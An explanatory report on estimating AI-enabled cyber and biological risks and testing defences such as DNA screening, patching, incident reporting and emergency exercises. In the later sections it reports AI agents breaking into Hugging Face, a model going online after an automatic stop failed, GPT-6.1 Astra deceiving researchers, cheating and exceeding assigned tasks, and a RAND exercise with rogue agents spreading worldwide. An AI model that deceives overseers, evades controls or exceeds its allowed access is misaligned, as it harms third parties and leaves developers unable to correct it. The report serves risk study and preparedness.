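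The team first estimated each quantity without AI, mainly from records of past attacks. It then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the quantities would change if attackers had AI that could solve certain test problems. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their reasons and answered again. The team repeatedly drew random values from those ranges to find out how widely the total could vary.

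This took so much of the experts' time that they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, a language model simulated five experts. The team tested the simulation on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. A few very high possible values raised the human average above the middle half of the results, so no single number summarises even this scenario well.

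Estimated risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in two. The decreases are partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those used for the estimate without AI, which lowered the average. The models assume that attackers can use AI without safeguards and that defenders don't improve, and both assumptions raise the estimates. The models also leave out entirely new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The models are more useful for identifying which assumption experts disagree about.

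*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $13.6 billion in yearly harm if cybercrime already costs the world $100 billion a year, $67.9 billion if it costs $500 billion, and $135.8 billion if it costs $1 trillion. Each estimate is about 13.6% of the assumed current losses, so the tenfold range reflects only uncertainty about those losses, not about the percentage.

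All three totals are so far above the paper's benchmark of $1 billion a year that they would exceed it even if the estimates contained a large error. But California's SB 53 applies its $1 billion threshold to a single incident, so a yearly total doesn't show whether a model crosses it.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines single large incidents in which malicious software spreads by itself and destroys data. In a small pilot survey, experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI gave many attackers the rare skill such software requires.

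The continuing panel's forecasts of cybercrime are easier to check, because the FBI publishes reported losses every year. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects these losses to rise from $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects $31 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2031. Comparing the forecasts with the FBI's totals over several years would show whether this panel tends to guess too high or too low, though a total near $31 billion for 2026 would not prove that AI caused the increase.

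### Public warnings as testimony

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi).

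The break-in at Hugging Face shook Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he said in a podcast, to give society time to strengthen its defences (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). The Associated Press reported that by mid-September Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, and that Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

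We can weigh these statements as testimony. The signatories work with unreleased models and may have seen things that outsiders have not, but they also have interests at stake. A warning can make a company's product sound powerful, and a coordinated slowdown could protect the companies that are ahead, although it could also cost them money. We can't read the 1,200 signatures as a poll, because nobody recorded how many employees saw the statement and chose not to sign. We also can't infer from a request for tools "if it ever becomes necessary" how likely the signatories think that is.

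The replies need the same scrutiny. The Associated Press reported that on September 14 President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Four days later, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that the companies' leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Trump's remark is evidence of what the US government was then inclined to do, but it includes no estimate of the risk. Even if the lawsuit is right about motives, the danger could still be real. Sceptics such as Thorstad and Gallow give us much more to assess, because they identify particular steps in the argument that they think fail.

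### Whether these numbers should guide policy

One objection to using such estimates is that they make guesses look like measurements. A reactor engineer can at least test pumps and valves, but a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of AI catastrophe has no comparable parts to test and may never learn whether that figure was reasonable. A minister who hears "5%" may also forget that a slightly different question produced 10%.

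People who refuse to put a number on a risk still make a judgement about its size. A government that spends nothing on screening DNA orders is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost. A written estimate at least lets other people challenge that judgement. It is better to ask whether a decision would change across the whole range of serious estimates.

A measure that halved the yearly risk of an outbreak costing $1 trillion would prevent $1.5 billion of expected damage a year if the risk were 0.3%, the median forecast of the 77 people in Parry and colleagues' study. It would prevent $25 million if the risk were 0.005%, and $5 billion if it were 1%. If the measure cost $20 million a year, about three-quarters of the forecasters should support it on these grounds alone, despite the 200-fold gap between the low and high figures. If it cost $4 billion a year, only about the most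 worried quarter should, and the government would need either better evidence or another reason to act.

Better evidence is sometimes available for much less than $4 billion. The original laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, enough to change whether a measure costing $2 billion or $3 billion would be worthwhile.

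Estimates are less suitable as a threshold for release, such as a rule that a company may release a model if experts put the yearly risk of catastrophe below 0.5%. The company could choose the experts and the wording of the question, so the median could fall above or below 0.5% without any change in the model. A rule based on something outsiders can check, such as whether a safeguard withstands an independent attack, is harder to manipulate.

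## Audits and trials of defences against misuse

Researchers can test a defence more directly than a forecast. They can place test orders with a DNA supplier, count the computers that still lack a security patch, or send staff fake phishing emails. A good test compares the result with what would have happened without the defence and allows for attackers who change their methods, but few published tests do both.

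### Screening DNA orders and customers

Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare each one with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and an expert examines any match. They also verify customers' identities and check that they have a legitimate use for the order. These checks work even if the customer got help from an open-weight model.

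Suppliers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen orders voluntarily. By the usual estimate, they hold about 80% of the world market. The share of dangerous orders they would stop could be different, because a malicious customer may not choose a supplier the way an ordinary one does. Audits have found gaps in screening.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They also want published information to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This is sensible, but it means outsiders have to judge screening mostly from averages.

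On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that NIST, a federal standards agency, has checked. NIST will also run its own tests of suppliers, which until now have largely vouched for their own screening.

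The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A machine must not run a job unless approved screening software has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, so nobody can measure its effects yet.

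Privately funded laboratories and companies fall outside the policy. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and may undercut competitors that do. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would instead direct the Secretary of Commerce to regulate suppliers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed the bill and noted that many leading US firms already meet its standards. Congress has not passed it or a similar bill in the House. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version.

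The UK published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory across the EU as part of its Biotech Act, which would need approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US rules may spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. That incentive would be much stronger if the rules covered the whole US market.

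### Finding an outbreak early

If screening fails, detecting the outbreak while it is small can still limit the damage. Many viruses pass from infected people into sewage, often before those people see a doctor. A laboratory can test the sewage for a particular virus or sequence the genetic material in it, and sequencing can reveal a variant that nobody was looking for.

In *Wastewater sequencing reveals early cryptic SARS-CoV-2 variant transmission*, Karthikeyan, Levy and colleagues (2022) found new variants in San Diego sewage up to 14 days before they found them in samples from patients. If infections double every three days, acting 14 days sooner means facing about one twenty-fifth as many cases. But the average lead was shorter, and the researchers already knew the virus. An entirely new virus is harder to recognise because sewage is full of harmless genetic material.

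Early detection also has to lead to action. After poliovirus was found in London's sewage in 2022, health officials offered a booster vaccine to every child in the city aged one to nine, although no patient there had developed paralysis. They had a vaccine ready, which they would not have for a new pathogen. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test that existing monitoring systems failed.

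### Clean air and protective equipment

Air filters, ultraviolet lamps and respirators work without anyone identifying the pathogen. Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation will prioritise defences of this kind. Laboratory tests show that these devices remove or inactivate airborne germs, but the tests do not measure how many infections the devices prevent in a building where people also eat together and touch one another.

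A trial published in 2025 tested ultraviolet devices in the shared areas of four South Australian care homes, comparing respiratory infections among residents in areas with and without working devices. Infections were about 9% lower with the devices, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second analysis of weekly infections found a reduction of about 12%. Residents could still infect one another in bedrooms or at close range, so the trial does not show how well cleaner air throughout a building would work.

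*Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest mask trial, which covered about 340,000 adults in 600 Bangladeshi villages. In the villages where the team gave out masks and encouraged people to wear them, proper use rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed COVID-19 with symptoms fell by about 9%. The 9% is the effect of promoting masks when most people still did not wear them properly, so the effect of wearing one is probably larger.

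A well-fitted respirator protects its wearer much better than the cloth and surgical masks in that trial. In a severe pandemic, a government might need respirators most for the people who keep hospitals, water and electricity running, and it would have to buy them beforehand. Neither trial involved a deliberate attack, but a filter works without identifying the pathogen, so it is harder to evade than a test for one virus.

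### The race to install repairs

Software users usually learn about a flaw when the software's maker announces it and releases a repair, known as a patch. Attackers learn about it at the same time, if they did not already know. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws on a US government list of those known to be used in attacks. Mass attacks appeared a median of five days after a flaw was disclosed, but organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the affected systems. At that pace, about 95% would still be unpatched on day five. Around 8% remained unpatched after a year.

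The list includes only flaws that somebody has attacked, and most flaws attract no known attack, so five days is not typical. The figures also predate the AI models that can write working attacks. These models have probably cut the time attackers need more than the time defenders need, because installing a patch on a working system still takes testing, downtime and permission.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

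On April 7, 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. It started with about 50 partners and added about 150 more in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large because only some partners answered its survey. That is a guess, since the partners who replied may be the ones with the most to report. Even less is known about the partners' repairs because, as Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without appearing in any public count.

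Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's search of open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. The May figures below for reports and repairs come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
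| Maintainer has released a repair | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a repair doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three repairs a day. Maintainers had had little time to act on some of the newest reports by November, and Anthropic can miss repairs that they make without an announcement. However, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the repair is available, and many users may not have installed it.

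The security company VulnCheck is much harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 repairs. According to Cornelißen, the counts differ because 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed list, whereas 629 includes any reported flaw for which a repair now exists. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain some of its tone.

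Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed were real, but those firms had reviewed only 17% of the total. A flaw can also be real but hardly matter. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe security flaws. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet decided on the other nine. At a rate like that, a volunteer can spend many hours on reports that don't improve security.

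VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding. This suggests that most of the flaws were not immediately useful to criminals. It may also mean that some repairs arrived in time, or that nobody noticed the attacks. Researchers would need a comparison group of similar, unscanned software to estimate how many attacks the project prevented.

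Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic has since published far more, though it reasonably keeps most unpatched flaws secret because a full list would help attackers. It publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding so outsiders can later confirm that the details have not changed.

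Repairs go faster when a company controls the code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used a less capable model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

### Why small organisations fall behind

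A large software company can assign a team to urgent repairs. A small hospital may have only one or two people looking after all its computers, and they can't restart a monitor while a patient is attached to it. The manufacturer may also have to approve an update to a medical device before the hospital can install it. Water and power companies have similar trouble updating their control equipment. They expected it to last for decades, and its maker may no longer support it.

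Local governments often pay for computers from annual budgets, so they may have to wait months for money to replace an unsafe system. Basic precautions are missing too. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September did not fully meet federal security-planning requirements. Some had never changed the default passwords on their equipment.

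Finding more flaws does little for these organisations, because they already have more fixes than they can install. Software that updates itself, or that a supplier runs for them, would help more. It shifts the work to a supplier with the staff to do it, though the organisations then depend more on that supplier. Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation will direct much of its cyber funding to organisations with fewer resources, but has not reported results.

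### Refunds, name checks and callbacks

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud, in which the victim is tricked into making the payment. The rule covers bank transfers within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals control.

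The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, reported that victims got back 86% of the money lost in eligible cases in the first three months. In 2023, when refunds were largely voluntary, victims of authorised fraud got back 67%. The comparison is imperfect because the newer figure leaves out cases the rule doesn't cover, but the rule seems to have helped victims recover money.

It is much less clear that the rule reduces fraud. Authorised losses still rose in 2025, its first full calendar year, though a national total cannot show whether they would have risen further without it. Some banks feared that customers who expected a refund would be less careful, which could also raise losses. It would be useful to compare payments covered by the rule with payments abroad, which it does not cover. If losses on payments abroad grew much faster, criminals had probably adapted.

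UK banks also check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account. The largest banks introduced this check in 2020, and euro-area banks have had to offer a similar one since October 2025. It works best against a criminal who poses as a known supplier but gives different account details, and does little for a customer who trusts the criminal and dismisses the warning. Because countries introduced the check at different times, researchers could compare each country's losses to false invoices before and after its introduction, which would be better evidence than the trend in a single country.

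Evidence on callbacks comes mainly from individual cases, such as the Arup and Singapore frauds, where one call to a known number would probably have stopped the first payment. But an incoming call can be part of the fraud. At a bank taking part in Glasswing, an attacker took over a customer's email account and then made calls posing as someone else to support a $1.5 million transfer. Mythos Preview helped staff to stop it, according to Anthropic. An incoming call should therefore never count as confirmation, however familiar the voice.

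### Training people to spot phishing

The best evidence on phishing training comes from a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sent ten simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 staff over eight months. Staff in the training groups got a short lesson when they clicked on a phishing link, while those in the control group got no lesson.

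Trained staff fell for the phishing emails only 1.7% less often. Many closed the lesson at once, and most sessions lasted a minute or less. The subject of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of staff clicked on an email about an Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. A criminal who uses AI to try many subjects could quickly find the effective ones, which might further reduce the small benefit of training.

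People who completed an interactive lesson did better, but they chose to complete it and may already have been more careful. The trial tested lessons given after a mistake, so it is weaker evidence about other forms of training. It also did not measure whether staff reported suspicious emails, and those reports can help a security team protect others.

Employers can also reduce the harm from clicking a phishing link. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 staff had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring physical security keys. A security key will not log in to a false website even if its owner is fooled. Google had no control group and is a rich technology company, but these limitations are much less likely to explain a fall to zero than a difference of 1.7%.

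### When finding flaws faster helps

Faster discovery helps defenders if they can find a flaw, repair it and update their systems before an attacker finds it. A maintainer might release a patch two weeks after a defender finds a flaw, which is the average Anthropic gives for a serious flaw. If half of the users install the patch in another 55 days, half are protected 69 days after the discovery. At that rate, most users are protected in time if attackers need a year to find the flaw, but not if they need only a month.

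Better AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster. It can also help to write patches, but it does much less to speed up a hospital's testing or a city's budget process. As flaws are found faster, security depends more on how quickly people install patches. A browser that updates itself should therefore become safer, while an old control system at a water plant becomes more dangerous. A patch can even increase the danger for people who are slow to install it, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes.

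The value of repairing flaws also depends on whether attackers would find the same ones. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates among Anthropic's findings, which suggests that different searchers often find the same flaws. Repairing a flaw that others are likely to find takes an opportunity away from attackers, and leaving it open is riskier. If software contains so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same ones, repairing a few hundred will barely slow an attacker down.

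Defenders gain time when they get the best models first. Anthropic now offers vetted security teams three levels of access with fewer safeguards. In Anthropic's test of 50 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 refused every one for ordinary users. At the access level meant for authorised attack testing, it completed 34, as many as with no safeguards (The Hacker News). This shows that the controls separate ordinary users from vetted teams on ordinary requests, but not how well they withstand someone determined to get past them or a criminal who steals a vetted team's account.

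The head start is also short. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, the lead that began with Glasswing in April had run out by November. By then, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to publish serious flaws after 30 days (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026)), instead of the usual 90. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers and gives attackers less time to find a flaw on their own, but it will expose more users if maintainers can't fix flaws, or their customers can't install the fixes, in time.

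Biology may favour attackers more than software does once an attack succeeds. A software company can copy a repair to millions of computers in a day, but the UK approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and most people waited longer for a dose. A virus also spreads without further effort from the attacker. If a researcher discovers a new way to harm people, often no owner can fix the weakness, so publishing it may help attackers much more than defenders.

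Defenders may have the advantage in biology before an attack succeeds. A hacker can try thousands of targets from a desk, but each failed attempt to make a pathogen uses up time and materials and may attract attention. DNA screening builds on this advantage by adding a check where attackers may have to deal with a supplier. Cleaner air and stockpiled respirators can be in place before anyone knows what the pathogen is, and they are useful against influenza in the meantime.

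## Exercises, outages and emergency plans

A defence that works in a trial can still fail in an emergency if something it depends on has stopped working. For example, backups don't help if the people who restore them can't get to the building. Trials of single defences rarely reveal these dependencies, so researchers study past large disruptions and rehearse possible future ones.

### How one failure causes others

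On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. That was less than 1% of the world's Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations that provide essential services. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed operations.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not process the changes fast enough. Engineers call this a cascading failure, in which one system's failure disables others that depend on it.

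Recovery can be delayed in the same way. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work, so flights were still late (Bengio and colleagues). An airport that had planned only for its own repairs would have missed this problem.

A widely used AI model could create the same kind of shared dependence. If hospitals, banks and power companies all ran their agents on one company's model, an outage at that company could stop all of those agents at once. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the UK institute's research priorities, which include overreliance on AI in energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications, and the risk that AI agents making connected decisions in financial markets could cause a crash.

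Wrong answers from an AI system may do more damage than an outage because people may not notice them. Suppose a hospital uses three AI systems to check drug doses, and each misses 10% of mistakes. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of mistakes get past all three, but if the systems run on the same model and miss the same mistakes, 10% get past.

Separate threats can also make each other worse. In May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, a ransomware attack forced Ireland's public health service to shut down its computers nationwide. Vaccinations continued, but doctors could not refer patients for COVID tests electronically, and full recovery took about four months. Estimating the damage from an outbreak and a cyberattack separately, then adding the two, would leave out the extra harm when a hospital faces both at once.

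### A rehearsal with rogue AI agents

RAND has run two-hour exercises about AI emergencies. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 sessions covering nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, the advisers learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

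Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants found it hard to choose a response before they knew who the attacker was, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as near Taiwan | Opponent |
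| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

Participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres the attacker might have reached and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

They also struggled to decide what to switch off. They did not know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with all the companies involved, some of them abroad. Some suggested building shutdown switches into machines, but two of the groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that could disable millions of machines would attract attackers, and using it by mistake could cause an outage like CrowdStrike's.

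Investigators have already faced a milder version of the attribution problem. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own agents had broken into the company's systems, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Participants in another RAND exercise disagreed about how quickly the government had to act. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that their advice depended on how they defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

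### What a simulation cannot prove

The designers of these exercises assumed that AI agents could spread through the world's computers, so the results are not evidence that they could. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control because the potential harm is so large. The exercises also can't show how well a real government would cope, because participants had no preparation and nobody would die if they chose badly. Participants asked for better ways to trace attacks and analyse AI models, but the exercises did not test whether these would have helped.

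Exercises are useful for finding gaps in preparation. If experienced officials don't know which systems to disconnect first, that is a problem even if the scenario being rehearsed never happens. A practical drill would give stronger evidence about some of these gaps. For example, a government could ask a cloud company to isolate one of its data centres and time how long it takes.

Canada's Privy Council Office also held an exercise with the think tank CIGI, a full day of discussion in spring 2025. CIGI's resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately, but describes its findings as preliminary.

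### Reporting an incident

A government can't respond to a loss of control that it doesn't know about. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

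The definition of a critical safety incident leaves gaps. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not qualify. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the AI news site TensorFeed, so a dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall outside it.

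Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed a voluntary EU code that commits them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within up to 15 days for some other harms. Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the code's effect on resilience.

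These deadlines are better suited to learning from an incident than to stopping one. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was over in days, and OpenAI could not have reported its role before discovering it. METR wants companies to keep a log of all such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take months, so METR also suggests shorter ones that would give the public the basic facts sooner.

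Governments also need a way to warn one another. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help with the problem in RAND's exercise, where American officials might mistake rogue AI agents for a Chinese attack. But a warning would help only if the other government believed it, and neither government can send one until it knows what has happened.

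### Stopping a model and withholding a release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. One system can stop a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Training runs without internet access, and jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has gone online.

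The thirty-five seconds do not include the time staff take to notice a problem and decide to act. In the September internet-access case, the automatic stop failed and the model kept running for hours after the alert. Staff saw warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A faster switch would not have helped unless somebody had decided to use it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers build strong safety cultures as well as secure systems.

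A halt system also can't undo damage or stop a copy running on somebody else's computers. CrowdStrike's customers were still repairing machines long after the company withdrew the update.

OpenAI has also shown that it will sometimes hold back a finished model. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), the model had tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

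OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away, which is good evidence that safety tests can change a commercial decision. It is weaker evidence that the company would accept a long delay, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI also ran the tests and set the standard itself. Cancelling a release protects customers, but it does not remove the danger from models inside the company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on a model OpenAI had never planned to release.

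### Two frameworks for preparing a society

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps. A society identifies and assesses a risk, then finds and compares possible responses, and finally puts the best ones in place and measures whether they work. The results inform the next round. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the team, illustrates this with road safety. Road deaths rose as cars spread, but began to fall around 1970 even though the number of cars kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. The cycle can be slow, since cars had been killing people for decades before deaths began to fall.

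Bernardi and colleagues recognise that AI may not allow that much time. They warn that some harm could be permanent if it goes unchecked even briefly. For example, if AI disrupted the job market badly enough to destabilise a society, the instability would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing how prepared a country is by measuring three things. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what a country can use straight after a shock, including emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training cybersecurity staff and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

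They tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological risks. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, the cybersecurity workforce and the government's own security practices. But they did not give Australia an overall score, because they had no standard for adequate preparation. They also left out loss of control, since researchers had not defined it well enough to measure a society's readiness for it.

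A high score on such indicators might also mislead. One source for the indicators was the Global Health Security Index, whose 2019 edition ranked the United States first for preparedness. COVID-19 then killed more than a million Americans. It is easier to count stockpiles and written plans than to judge whether leaders will use them well, so researchers should check any such framework against how countries perform in real emergencies.

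### Resilience funding and AI investment

The sums promised for resilience are tiny compared with investment in AI. Zaremba is the source for the OpenAI Foundation's first grants, and Bengio and colleagues are the source for all other figures below.

| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's first AI resilience grants | Over $130 million |
| OpenAI's support for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity | $50 million |
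| Anthropic's funding for work on AI's economic effects | $10 million |
| AISI's grants for protecting societal systems | Up to £4 million |
| Societal Resilience Fund from Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million |
| Private investment in generative AI in 2024 | $33.9 billion |
| Pledges for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project | $500 billion over four years |

The first five commitments total roughly $200 million, which is less than 0.2% of the average yearly amount pledged for Stargate. The OpenAI Foundation has also promised $25 billion over an unspecified number of years, but that covers curing diseases as well as AI resilience.

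The table exaggerates the gap because it leaves out ordinary spending on things like hospital generators and public-health laboratories, which also protect people from AI-enabled harm. Some of the money pledged for data centres may also never be spent. A fairer measure would be how much of the protection people need still lacks funding, but nobody has a good estimate.

Companies have a weak incentive to fill the gap. A power company that installs a better backup system pays the full cost, while nearby hospitals and shops get much of the benefit. AI developers also bear only part of the cost of the harm their systems cause. Governments could strengthen these incentives through taxes, subsidies or liability rules. RAND (2026) argues that governments have an economic reason to act, because the value of AI to a country depends on what is left after the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption.

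### How far resilience can reach

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for relying mainly on resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and regulation limits its use in risky fields. That would give societies time to learn from failures. They also point out that a model often lacks the information needed to detect misuse. A phishing email can look like ordinary marketing, so an email provider may be better placed than the model to stop it.

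They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies' safeguards. This is a reasonable concern after the CrowdStrike failure. But spreading a dangerous ability also gives it to more attackers, so the argument works best where defenders can use the same ability to protect themselves.

Zaremba's comparison of AI with fire and electricity also supports adaptation, but people could learn from fires and electrical accidents because most of society survived each one. Zaremba does not rely on adaptation alone, and lists the safety of AI models among the OpenAI Foundation's priorities.

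In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom argues that some inventions might not allow this kind of learning. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys civilisation by default. He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 attackers worldwide, far more than emergency services could cope with.

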